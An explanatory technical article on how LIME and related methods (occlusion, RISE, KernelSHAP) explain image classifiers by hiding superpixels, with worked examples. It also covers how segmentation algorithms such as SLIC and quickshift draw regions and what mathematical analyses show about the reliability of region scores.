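# Superpixel-based explanations of image classifiers: what the regions mean and whether the model uses them

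## How hiding parts of an image yields an explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "electric guitar" or "Labrador". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores using millions of numbers learned from labelled photographs. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture got a particular score. A superpixel-based explanation is one way to look for the reason without examining them. It divides the picture into patches, called superpixels, hides them in many combinations, and records what the classifier returns each time. It then gives each patch a number for its effect on the score and shows the original picture with the highest-scoring patches highlighted.

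The method only requires feeding images to a classifier and reading its scores, so it works on any classifier, whatever its internal design. Its best-known form is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME to help people decide when to trust a prediction. Accuracy is a poor guide to this. One of the paper's text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training, but LIME's explanations showed that its predictions depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

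### From pixels to regions

LIME explains one label at a time. For a single label, such as "Labrador", the classifier is a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number, usually a probability. The obvious approach of explaining that output by giving every pixel its own number works badly.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and most of its information lies in the relationships among many pixels. Changing one pixel hardly affects the classifier's score, as Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. Changing thousands of scattered pixels at once can affect it too much. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn of adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values change the score greatly. They add that the number of possible on/off patterns doubles with every pixel, and that a larger set of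 patterns takes more samples to cover. Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that nobody can make sense of an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features each contribute a little.

The explanation needs units larger than single pixels. A superpixel is a group of pixels, usually adjacent and similar in colour, that a segmentation algorithm treats as one unit. A segmentation is the division of one image into such units. Some methods use grid squares or outlines of whole objects instead, so "region" here means any unit that an explanation switches on or off. With $d$ regions, each altered version of the image can be described by a list of $d$ ones and zeros, with one for a region left alone and zero for a hidden region. This list is called the interpretable representation. For text, it records which words are present, even if the classifier works on long vectors of numbers that no person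 could read.

The explanation is a second, much simpler model, called the surrogate model, that approximates the classifier's score from the list of ones and zeros. The surrogate is nearly always linear, which means it adds up one fixed number per region, called the region score.

### LIME, step by step

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe the procedure as the widely used software implements it. By default, the software divides the image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position. An ordinary photograph yields around a hundred superpixels.

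LIME then produces new pictures, 1,000 by default. For each one it tosses a fair coin for every region, which gives an on/off vector $z_i$ of length $d$. Regions with a one keep their original pixels, and in regions with a zero a replacement takes over. If $\xi_u$ is the original value of pixel $u$, $\bar\xi_u$ its replacement and $j$ the region that contains it, the new picture has the value

$$x_{i,u} = z_{i,j}\,\xi_u + (1 - z_{i,j})\,\bar\xi_u .$$

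Many image classifiers cannot handle missing data. *LIMEtree* (2020) stresses that a region then cannot truly be removed, so it has to be replaced with something. By default, the software fills each region with that region's mean colour, which turns a patch of grass into a flat green shape. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) treats the replacement colour and the fineness of the segmentation as the two settings that define this kind of image representation, and both can change the explanation.

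The classifier scores all the new pictures, which is the slow step. In 2016, explaining one prediction by Inception, an image network from Google, took around ten minutes.

Next comes the fit. LIME looks for the surrogate $g$, from a family $G$ of simple models, that solves

$$\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{i} \pi_i \bigl(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The sum measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the classifier's scores, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. The weights $\pi_i$ make pictures close to the original count for more, since the aim is to describe the classifier's behaviour near this one picture, and a linear model would have little hope of describing it everywhere. By default

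$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D_i = 1 - \sqrt{k_i/d}, \qquad \nu = 0.25,$$

where $k_i$ is the number of regions left on. $D_i$ is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the vector $z_i$ and the vector of all ones that stands for the untouched picture.

Finally, the software highlights the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five. It can also mark those with the most negative coefficients in another colour, to show what counted against the label.

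The 2016 paper describes a framework and one instance of it, but includes little of this default recipe. The differences matter when someone reports a result "for LIME".

| Choice | 2016 paper | Common implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden region becomes | grey | its own mean colour |
| Which regions stay on | a random number of them, picked at random | a coin toss for each region |
| Distance to the original | L2 (straight-line) distance for images | cosine distance between on/off vectors |
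| Fit | select K regions with Lasso, then least squares | ridge regression on all regions |
| Number of samples | left open; 15,000 in the simulated tests on text | 1,000 |

Lasso is a form of regression that forces many coefficients to exactly zero, so the paper's surrogate uses at most K regions. Ridge regression only shrinks coefficients towards zero. With 1,000 samples and about a hundred regions, the shrinkage is weak enough that Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

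The changes to sampling and distance have larger consequences. *Explainers in the Wild* (2021) also gives cosine distance between on/off vectors as the standard choice, which depends only on how many regions are off. Hiding a region that covers a speck of collar therefore gives the same distance from the original as hiding one that covers the whole sky. *Low-level building blocks*, part of the documentation for the software package visualime, describes the measure as a rough approximation that does poorly when regions differ greatly in size.

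Because the default software tosses a coin for each region, it fits its "local" model almost entirely to pictures with about half of their regions blanked out. With 100 regions, about 96% of samples have between 40 and 60 visible, and their weights under the formula above range from 0.34 to 0.67. Samples close to the original, with 90 or more regions visible, almost never occur. The paper's own scheme, in which every number of visible regions is equally likely, would produce one about a tenth of the time.

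### Three regions by hand

A small case shows what the fit does with the classifier's answers. Suppose a segmentation has divided a photograph of a dog into three regions: A covers the face, B the body and C the sky. Suppose also that the classifier's score for "dog" follows the rule

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.1B + 0 \cdot C + 0.2AB,$$

where each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if not. The face adds 0.6, the body adds 0.1, the sky adds nothing, and face and body together earn a bonus of 0.2. LIME has no access to this rule. It has only the scores, and with three regions there are just eight possible pictures, so it can use all of them. Let them count equally and leave out the penalty.

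| A | B | C | Classifier | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Because the eight pictures cover every on/off combination of the three regions, the least-squares coefficient of a region is the mean score with the region on minus the mean score with it off. This gives 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for A, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for B, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for C. The intercept is 0.05, so the surrogate is $g = 0.05 + 0.7A + 0.2B$. Garreau and Mardaoui derive a formula for the case of equal weights that gives the same coefficients. In their formula, the coefficient is twice the difference between the mean score with the region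 on and the overall mean, which is 0.5 here.

The body's own effect is 0.1, but its region score is 0.2. Showing the body raises the classifier's score by 0.1 when the face is hidden and by 0.3 when the face is visible. The surrogate has only one coefficient for the body, so it uses the average. This splits the joint bonus equally between the face and the body, and the output doesn't show that a bonus exists. A classifier that added 0.7 for the face and 0.2 for the body, with no joint bonus, would get the same region scores.

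Local fidelity, the usual check on the fit, would not indicate a problem either. It measures how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's scores on the altered pictures. People often report it as R², the share of the variation in those scores that the surrogate accounts for, which is 0.98 here.

With the default weights restored, the coefficients become roughly 0.75 for the face and 0.25 for the body, because pictures with both visible now count for more. The sky gets a spurious coefficient of 0.002. So the scores depend on the weighting rule as well as the classifier, even when the sample includes every possible picture and therefore has no randomness.

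### The guitar and the Labrador

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar. Inception's top three labels for it were "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They ran LIME once for each label, with K set to 10, and displayed the regions with positive weight against a greyed-out background.

The first label, electric guitar, is wrong, but its explanation is the most useful of the three. The visible regions include the acoustic guitar's fretboard, which looks much like an electric guitar's. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that such an explanation can increase trust in a classifier even when its top answer is wrong, because it shows that the mistake is reasonable.

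That conclusion goes beyond what LIME computed, which is that the score for "electric guitar" tends to be higher when certain patches of pixels are visible. People who looked at the patches supplied the word "fretboard". The patches also contain strings, parallel metal bars and a long straight edge, and the region scores are the same whichever of these the network responds to. The fretboard account may well be right, but the picture would look equally convincing if the network were sensitive to parallel lines.

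### Occlusion, RISE and KernelSHAP

Other methods also hide parts of the picture and measure how the score changes. Pihlgren and Främling describe a pipeline that they all share: segment, sample, perturb, predict, attribute. The three most common methods related to LIME each change one or two of these stages, and the dog photograph is a small enough example to work through with all three.

The simplest method is occlusion, which hides one part at a time and takes the drop in the score as that part's importance. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by moving a grey square across the image, so it needed neither a segmentation nor a surrogate. In one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". For the three regions, occlusion gives the face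 an importance of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, the body 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the sky 0. These add up to 1.1, although the whole picture scores only 0.9 more than the blank one, because hiding either the face or the body removes their joint bonus, which is therefore counted twice. The total can also be too low. If either of two regions is enough to secure the label, hiding only one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant.

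RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many parts at once, as LIME does, but without superpixels, which in the view of Petsiuk and colleagues may not capture the correct regions. It draws a coarse grid of random ones and zeros, enlarges it to the size of the picture with smooth transitions between cells, and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the picture by this mask darkens some areas and leaves others. The smoothing keeps sharp artificial edges out of the altered pictures. There is no regression afterwards. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ in image $I$ is the average score over masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

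$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\bigr],$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. The same rule on the three regions gives 0.85 for the face, 0.6 for the body and 0.5 for the sky. The sky's 0.5 is no sign of influence; it is the overall average, which any irrelevant region would get. Only the differences between RISE scores carry information. Subtract 0.5 from each and double the result, and LIME's 0.7, 0.2 and 0 return exactly.

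KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. The motive comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the regions to a blank picture one after another and noting how much each raises the score on arrival. The Shapley value of a region is its average contribution over all possible orders. In a formula, with $F$ the set of all $d$ regions and $f(S)$ the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible,

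$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before region $i$. Three regions have six possible orders. The face adds 0.8 in the three orders where the body comes before it and 0.6 in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the body and 0 for the sky. The values sum to 0.9, which is the difference between the model's scores for the full image and the blank one.

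Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that within the class of explanations that add up one number per region, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The explanation must reproduce the classifier's score for the original picture. A feature absent from the original must get zero. And if the classifier changes so that a region's contribution grows or stays level in every combination, its score must not fall. Computing the formula directly means scoring up to $2^d$ pictures, which is hopeless for a hundred regions. Lundberg and Lee's practical result is that a weighted linear regression like LIME's yields the same values, provided that there is no complexity penalty and that a picture with $k$ of its $d$ regions visible gets the weight

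$$\pi(k) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d - k)} .$$

With a limited number of pictures, the regression gives an estimate. In their tests, it reached similar accuracy with fewer pictures than sampling the orders directly.

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the full picture and the blank one, which forces its surrogate to match the classifier on both. LIME has no such constraint, and in the table above its surrogate gives the full picture 0.95 where the classifier gives 1.0, so it fails the first condition. KernelSHAP also gives high weights to individual pictures with very few or very many regions visible, while LIME's default weighting favours only those with many.

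| Scoring rule | Face (A) | Body (B) | Sky (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RISE's average when visible | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

LIME and KernelSHAP give the same results here because no bonus in the rule for the dog photograph requires more than two regions. If a bonus of 0.2 required all three regions, equal-weight LIME would assign 0.05 of it to each region, and KernelSHAP would assign about 0.067 to each.

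KernelSHAP shares LIME's difficulty of representing a missing region. Lundberg and Lee define the output for an image with a missing region as the classifier's average output over everything that region might have contained, given the visible regions. This average is hard to compute for images. If one assumes that the regions are independent and the classifier is linear, it reduces to filling the missing region with a fixed average value, which is similar to LIME's replacement step.

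### Two separate questions

All four rules take the list of regions as given, so we can't use them to check whether it was the right list. "Right" can mean two things here.

The meaningfulness of a region is the degree to which people recognise it as one nameable thing or part. A superpixel that follows the outline of a dog's ear is meaningful, but one that joins half the ear to a piece of similarly brown sofa is not. Anybody can judge this from the segmented picture without knowing which classifier is being studied.

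The other is vocabulary match, the agreement between the units an explanation uses and the properties the classifier responds to. This depends on the classifier, so inspecting the regions alone cannot establish it.

Ribeiro and colleagues required that the regions make sense to people but left open whether the model uses them. They wrote that an interpretable explanation needs a representation that people can understand "regardless of the actual features used by the model". In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for general readers published by O'Reilly, they presented this freedom as a benefit, because one can perturb components that people understand even when the model works with far more complicated ones. This makes the explanation easier to understand, but whether it still describes the classifier has to be tested for each segmentation and each model.

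Their own paper describes a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and the check would fail on it. Even if such a photograph were cut into perfect regions that any viewer could name, such as a face, a hat and a chair, no list of present and absent regions could express what the classifier responds to, because the tint covers them all equally. Mean-colour replacement makes the problem worse, because the average colour of a sepia patch is still sepia, so the tint remains in every altered picture.

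Conversely, a ragged patch of fur that nobody could name might coincide closely with a texture a network is sensitive to. Sometimes a region is both recognisable and used by the model, but still surprising. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier might detect cows by the grass around them, and grass is easy for a segmentation algorithm to isolate and for a person to recognise.

A good fit does not settle the second question. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the altered pictures to estimate an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what changes the classifier's output, and showing users the estimate. This is a sensible way to warn users when regions interact too strongly for a linear surrogate. But all the altered pictures come from switching the same regions on and off. If the property that changes the classifier's output stays constant across them, as the tint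 does, no region score can reflect it.

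## How segmentation algorithms draw the regions

LIME's software segments images by calling *skimage.segmentation*, a module of scikit-image, a free image-processing library for Python. The usual choices are SLIC, quickshift, the Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher algorithm and compact watershed. All four are older than LIME, and people first used them for tasks such as compressing images or outlining objects. Each takes the pixel values and a few settings and gives every pixel a region number, without using the classifier or any list of object categories. With the same settings, a photograph therefore gets the same regions whether the label being explained is "Labrador" or "electric guitar", and whichever network produced the label.

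### SLIC

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) introduced simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC) in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. SLIC adapts k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In SLIC, the points are pixels with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. The colour coordinates come from CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people.

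The user chooses the number of regions, $k$, and SLIC places the initial cluster centres on a grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, where $N$ is the number of pixels. It then shifts each centre to the spot in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, to avoid starting on an edge or a noisy pixel. Each pixel joins the nearest centre whose surrounding square of side $2S$ contains it, and each centre moves to the average of its pixels. After about ten rounds of these two steps, SLIC reassigns any pixels separated from the rest of their cluster to a neighbouring region.

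Colour and position have different units, so "nearest" needs a definition. SLIC uses

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the colour distance between pixel and centre, $d_s$ is their distance in pixels, and $m$ is the compactness. With $m = 10$, one full grid step counts as much as a colour difference of 10. A low compactness lets regions follow colour edges into ragged shapes, and a high one pushes them towards squares.

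Dividing a 224 by 224 photograph into 64 regions gives $S = 28$. A pixel at the tip of a brown dog's ear lies between two centres, one in the fur and one in a tan cushion. The pixel's colour is closer to the fur's, but its position is closer to the cushion's centre.

| Centre | $d_c$ | $d_s$ | $D$ at $m = 10$ | $D$ at $m = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 6 | 21 | 9.6 | 16.2 |
| Cushion | 12 | 7 | 12.3 | 13.0 |

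At compactness 10, the pixel is assigned to the dog region, and at 20 it is assigned to the cushion region. The assignment switches at about 14.7, where the two distances are equal. At 20, hiding the cushion region also hides the tip of the ear, even though the picture and the classifier haven't changed.

K-means reduces the total squared distance between points and their centres, so SLIC tends to produce compact regions of even colour. The parameter $m$ sets the balance between compactness and evenness of colour, and no value is right in general. According to the scikit-image documentation, a good setting depends strongly on the image's contrast and the shapes in it, and it is best to try values from 0.01 to 100. A value copied from an old script may have a different effect now, because scikit-image handled compactness differently from the original SLIC code until a fix between versions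 0.8 and 0.9 (Nunez-Iglesias, 2013, *slic segmentation*, mailing-list message).

### Quickshift

Quickshift uses the same five coordinates but has no starting centres and no target number of regions. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes how scikit-image's version works. It first computes a density for each pixel $p$, which is high when many similar pixels lie close by:

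$$P(p) = \sum_{q} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_s^2 + r^2 d_c^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here $d_s$ and $d_c$ are the distances in position and colour between $p$ and another pixel $q$, $h$ is the kernel size, and $r$ is the colour ratio. The sum covers a square window that reaches $3h$ pixels from $p$ in each direction. A pixel beside a sharp edge has a lower density than one in the middle of an evenly coloured patch, because the pixels across the edge add almost nothing to the sum. The software adds a tiny random number to each density to break ties.

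Quickshift then links each pixel to the nearest pixel in its window that has a higher density, where distance again combines position and colour. It removes links longer than the maximum distance. The remaining links lead from each pixel through pixels of increasing density to a local peak, and all pixels that lead to the same peak form one superpixel. The algorithm does not minimise an overall objective function.

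A larger kernel size smooths the density and leaves fewer peaks. A smaller maximum distance cuts more links and produces more regions. A higher ratio gives colour more weight relative to position.

Garreau calculated the expected number of peaks in an evenly coloured area with slight noise. A pixel is a peak only if it has the highest density in its window, and in such an area every pixel in the window is about equally likely to have it. When the maximum distance is large, this gives roughly one region per window, or one per $(6h)^2$ pixels, where $h$ is the kernel size. Doubling the kernel size therefore cuts the number of regions to about a quarter.

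### The Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher algorithm

Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher published their algorithm in 2004. It treats the picture as a network in which each pixel has a link to its neighbours, and the weight of a link is the colour difference between its two pixels. At the start every pixel is a component of its own. The algorithm goes through the links from the weakest to the strongest, and whenever a link of weight $w$ connects two different components $C_1$ and $C_2$, it merges them if

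$$w \le \min\!\left(\mathrm{Int}(C_1) + \frac{t}{|C_1|},\; \mathrm{Int}(C_2) + \frac{t}{|C_2|}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Int}(C)$ measures the variation inside a component. It is the weight of the heaviest link in the set of links that holds the component together at the lowest total weight. $|C|$ is the number of pixels in the component. The constant $t$, called the scale in scikit-image, makes merging easier for small components.

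Suppose $t$ is 100 and the weakest link between two components has weight 10. If both are patches of smooth sky with 500 pixels and an internal variation of 2, the threshold is 2.2 and they stay separate. If they are patches of grass of the same size with an internal variation of 9.9, the threshold is 10.1 and they merge. Two single pixels have no internal variation, but their threshold is 100, so they merge too. The same colour step can therefore count as a boundary in the sky and as ordinary texture in the grass.

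This algorithm doesn't minimise a total either, but Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher proved that applying the merging rule in this order gives a segmentation that is neither too fine nor too coarse. A segmentation is too fine if the rule finds no boundary between some pair of neighbouring regions, and too coarse if one could split its regions further without making it too fine. The scale controls the number of regions only indirectly. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to another implementation of LIME, warns that a badly set scale can produce an "unintelligible maze".

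### Compact watershed

The watershed algorithm treats an image as a landscape whose height at each pixel is how sharply the brightness changes there, so edges become ridges and even areas become valleys. It then floods the landscape from a set of starting points called markers. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe the flooding as a queue that starts with the pixels next to the markers. The lowest pixel leaves the queue first and takes the label of the basin that reached it, and its unlabelled neighbours then join the queue. In effect, each pixel is assigned to the marker from which water can reach it over the lowest ridge.

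Without chosen markers, scikit-image's watershed algorithm starts a basin at every local minimum. Noisy images have a great many minima, so users usually request a fixed number of markers. Compact watershed, which Peer Neubert and Peter Protzel published in 2014, adds a penalty that grows with distance from the marker. According to the scikit-image documentation, this makes it harder to flood faraway pixels, so the regions are more regular. As in SLIC, the compactness setting controls the trade-off between following edges and keeping a regular shape.

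### Default settings

LIME's documentation lists the segmentation setting as empty by default and says users can supply any of scikit-image's segmentation functions. If the setting is left empty, LIME's source code calls quickshift with parameter values quite different from scikit-image's defaults. Snyk's page of code examples, *lime.wrappers.scikit_image.SegmentationAlgorithm*, reproduces the relevant lines. VisuaLIME uses SLIC unless the user picks another algorithm.

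| Algorithm | scikit-image | LIME's code | VisuaLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 100 regions, compactness 10 | | 250 regions, compactness 2 |
| Quickshift | kernel size 5, maximum distance 10, ratio 1 | kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2 | kernel size 5, maximum distance 6, ratio 0.7 |
| Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | scale 1, smoothing 0.8, at least 20 pixels | | scale 250, smoothing 0.6, at least 45 pixels |
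| Compact watershed | markers at local minima, compactness 0 | | 250 markers, compactness 0.001 |

Like LIME, the explanation library Xplique uses quickshift. The R version of LIME has a SLIC function (RDocumentation, 2025) and sets the target number of regions to 50. SHAP, the package that implements KernelSHAP, has no default superpixel algorithm. Users supply the regions for its KernelSHAP routine, and its image tools split the picture into rectangles.

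LIME sets quickshift's maximum distance to 200, which has no effect because the other two settings keep every link much shorter. The kernel size of 4 makes the window reach 12 pixels each way, so its corners are 17 pixels from the centre. The ratio of 0.2 shrinks colour differences to a fifth, so even the most different colours on a screen are only about 52 apart. Combining these two distances gives a maximum link length of about 55.

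In flat areas, the kernel size alone sets the number of regions. With LIME's setting, Garreau's formula gives one region per 576 pixels, or about 87 regions for a blank picture of 224 by 224 pixels (ignoring effects near the border). An ordinary photograph yields about a hundred, so the count depends more on the size of the picture than on how many things are in it.

### Typical failures

All four algorithms have trouble separating a dark dog from a dark sofa. In SLIC, the colour term nearly vanishes, so pixels are grouped mostly by position and the boundary runs midway between two cluster centres, wherever those are. Watershed has no ridge between the dog and the sofa to stop the flooding. Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher can merge the two if their colours nearly match at just one point of the outline, because its merging rule uses only the smallest colour difference between neighbouring pixels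 on either side.

Quickshift finds strong edges reliably. Garreau proved that it separates two evenly coloured areas with high probability if their colours differ by at least three times the kernel size. The proof covers kernel sizes of 5 and above. If the same rule holds at LIME's setting of 4, the colours must differ by at least 12 after the ratio scales them down, or 60 before, where black and white are 100 apart. Quickshift may still find weaker edges, but without this guarantee.

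Any algorithm that groups pixels by colour tends to split objects with strong patterns, such as cutting a zebra into stripes. The Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher rule keeps rough grass in one region because the variation is present throughout, but it separates a zebra's stripes because each one is smooth inside and differs sharply from the next.

Quickshift also splits nearly uniform areas. Garreau shows a photograph in which it divides one such rectangle into 56 superpixels with scikit-image's default settings. According to his analysis, a pixel's density in a flat area depends mainly on how close its colour is to the average. The colour differences between pixels there are camera noise, so the noise determines the density peaks that define the regions. Quickshift would therefore divide two photographs of the same clear sky, taken moments apart, into different regions.

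In a perfectly uniform area, such as the white background of a product picture, pixels differ only in the random numbers used to break ties. LIME draws a new random seed for the segmentation at each call unless the user fixes it, so the regions in such an area can differ between two explanations of the same file. Smoothing the picture beforehand reduces the influence of noise but blurs faint edges.

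The number of regions varies with the algorithm, the settings and the image. scikit-image compares the four algorithms on one portrait of an astronaut, with settings chosen for the demonstration. Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher gives 194 regions, SLIC 196 (250 were requested), watershed 256 and quickshift 695. LIME's surrogate has one coefficient per region, so its default of 1,000 altered pictures would provide fewer than 1.5 pictures per coefficient for the quickshift regions.

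The number of superpixels also depends on the image's resolution. In one of Garreau's examples, quickshift found 20 superpixels in a reduced photograph and 87 in the original, which was twice as wide and twice as high. Across three collections of photographs, halving the width and height divided the count by 3.8 to 4.3 on average when no maximum distance applied, as is effectively the case in LIME. A user who gives LIME a larger copy of the same picture will get an explanation in much smaller pieces unless they increase the kernel size in proportion.

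### What boundary benchmarks measure

Despite these faults, the algorithms suited LIME well. They need no training, so they work on a blood smear as readily as on a holiday photograph. They reduce tens of thousands of pixels to a hundred or so units, few enough to fit a surrogate and to show to a person. They also need little computation compared with the classifier. Achanta and colleagues timed them on a 320 by 240 image, using an ordinary computer of the time. SLIC took 0.36 seconds, quickshift took 4.66, and Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher took 1.08 including a search for good settings.

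They also had good scores on segmentation benchmarks. Achanta and colleagues used two measures on the Berkeley collection of 300 photographs, each with about ten segmentations drawn by people. Boundary recall is the share of the hand-drawn edges that have a superpixel boundary within two pixels. Under-segmentation error measures how far superpixels spill over those edges. To calculate it, Achanta and colleagues added up, for each hand-drawn region, the full areas of all superpixels that had more than 5% of their area inside the region. They then subtracted the picture's area from the total and divided the result by the picture's area. In a picture of 1,000 pixels, a single superpixel of 100 pixels that straddles an outline is counted twice, which gives an error of 0.1.

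The comparison also included a practical task, in which a separate program used the superpixels to label objects from 21 classes in another set of photographs. Normalized cuts and Turbopixels are older algorithms that produce very regular regions.

| Algorithm | Boundary recall | Under-segmentation error | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | 0.84 | 0.23 | 74.6% |
| SLIC | 0.82 | 0.19 | 76.9% |
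| Quickshift | 0.79 | 0.20 | 75.1% |
| Normalized cuts | 0.68 | 0.22 | 75.9% |
| Turbopixels | 0.61 | 0.24 | 62.0% |

The boundary scores are for about 500 superpixels per image, several times as many as LIME typically uses. Boundary recall falls when the regions are fewer and larger.

Neither measure penalises cutting an object into pieces. A patch from the middle of a dog's flank crosses no outline, so it adds nothing to the under-segmentation error, but nobody could tell what it showed. Boundary recall is even easier to satisfy. A grid of 5 by 5 pixel squares would get a perfect score on any photograph, because every pixel lies within two pixels of a boundary. Good scores show that superpixels seldom mix an object with its surroundings, which helps make them meaningful but doesn't ensure that people can recognise each one as a single thing or part.

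Achanta and colleagues describe superpixels as "perceptually meaningful atomic regions", and for their purposes the important word is "atomic". In their labelling task, a trained program determines which superpixels belong to the same object. LIME shows superpixels to a person without this step. Even in the labelling task, boundary recall did not reliably predict accuracy. Turbopixels had the lowest recall and accuracy, but normalized cuts was more accurate than Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher despite having far lower recall.

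## What mathematics shows about region scores

A segmentation can score well on boundary benchmarks and still split whatever the classifier responds to. For very simple classifiers, the correct explanation is obvious, so one can calculate exactly how such a split affects an explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui did this for LIME. If LIME failed on a classifier that only checks whether a few pixels are bright, there would be little reason to trust it on a deep network.

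### The limit of many samples

The dog photograph had three regions and eight possible altered pictures, so LIME could use them all. With 100 regions there are about 10³⁰, and LIME draws 1,000 at random. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the region scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. Without the ridge penalty, the score of region $j$ tends to

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c}\Bigl(\sigma_1\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]\Bigr).$$

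Here $f$ is the classifier's score for an altered picture, $\pi$ is that picture's weight, $z_j$ is 1 if region $j$ is visible and 0 if hidden, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible coin tosses. The constants $c$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of regions $d$ and the kernel width $\nu$, which controls how fast the weights fall as more regions are hidden.

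With a very wide kernel, every picture counts equally. The four constants then tend to 1/4, −1/2, 1 and 0, and the formula shrinks to

$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr).$$

As in the dog example, this equals the mean with the region on minus the mean with it off. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies this quantity as the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value averages a region's effect over all combinations of the other regions, weighting each combination equally.

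LIME's default kernel is narrower, but with 100 regions this makes little difference. Nearly all samples have about half of their regions visible, and the default weights have roughly the same effect as raising each region's chance of being visible from 50% to 51%. The weights matter more when there are few regions. They make the on/off variables slightly dependent on one another, so part of a bonus that two regions share can end up in the score of a third, which is how the sky got its spurious 0.002.

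In the limit, if a classifier's score is the sum of two parts, each region's score is the sum of the scores it would get from the two parts separately.

### How many samples it takes

The proof includes a guarantee about sample size. Suppose the classifier's output never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. With probability at least $1 - \eta$, the list of region scores lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its limit if the number of samples satisfies

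$$n \ge \max\!\left(2^{15} d^4 e^{2/\nu^2},\; \frac{2^{21} d^7 \max(M, M^2)\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

Because of the factor $d^7$, doubling the number of regions multiplies the number of pictures required by at least 128. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, $M$ is 1. With 100 regions, the default kernel width of 0.25, a distance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 10⁵¹ pictures. Only 10³⁰ different ones exist, so scoring all of them would take less computation.

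The bound is far too pessimistic to tell a user how many samples to draw, and Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that it gives poor control when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow. Much of the pessimism comes from one step in the proof, which allows every picture's weight to be as low as that of the completely blank one, about 0.0003, when a typical picture's weight is about 0.5.

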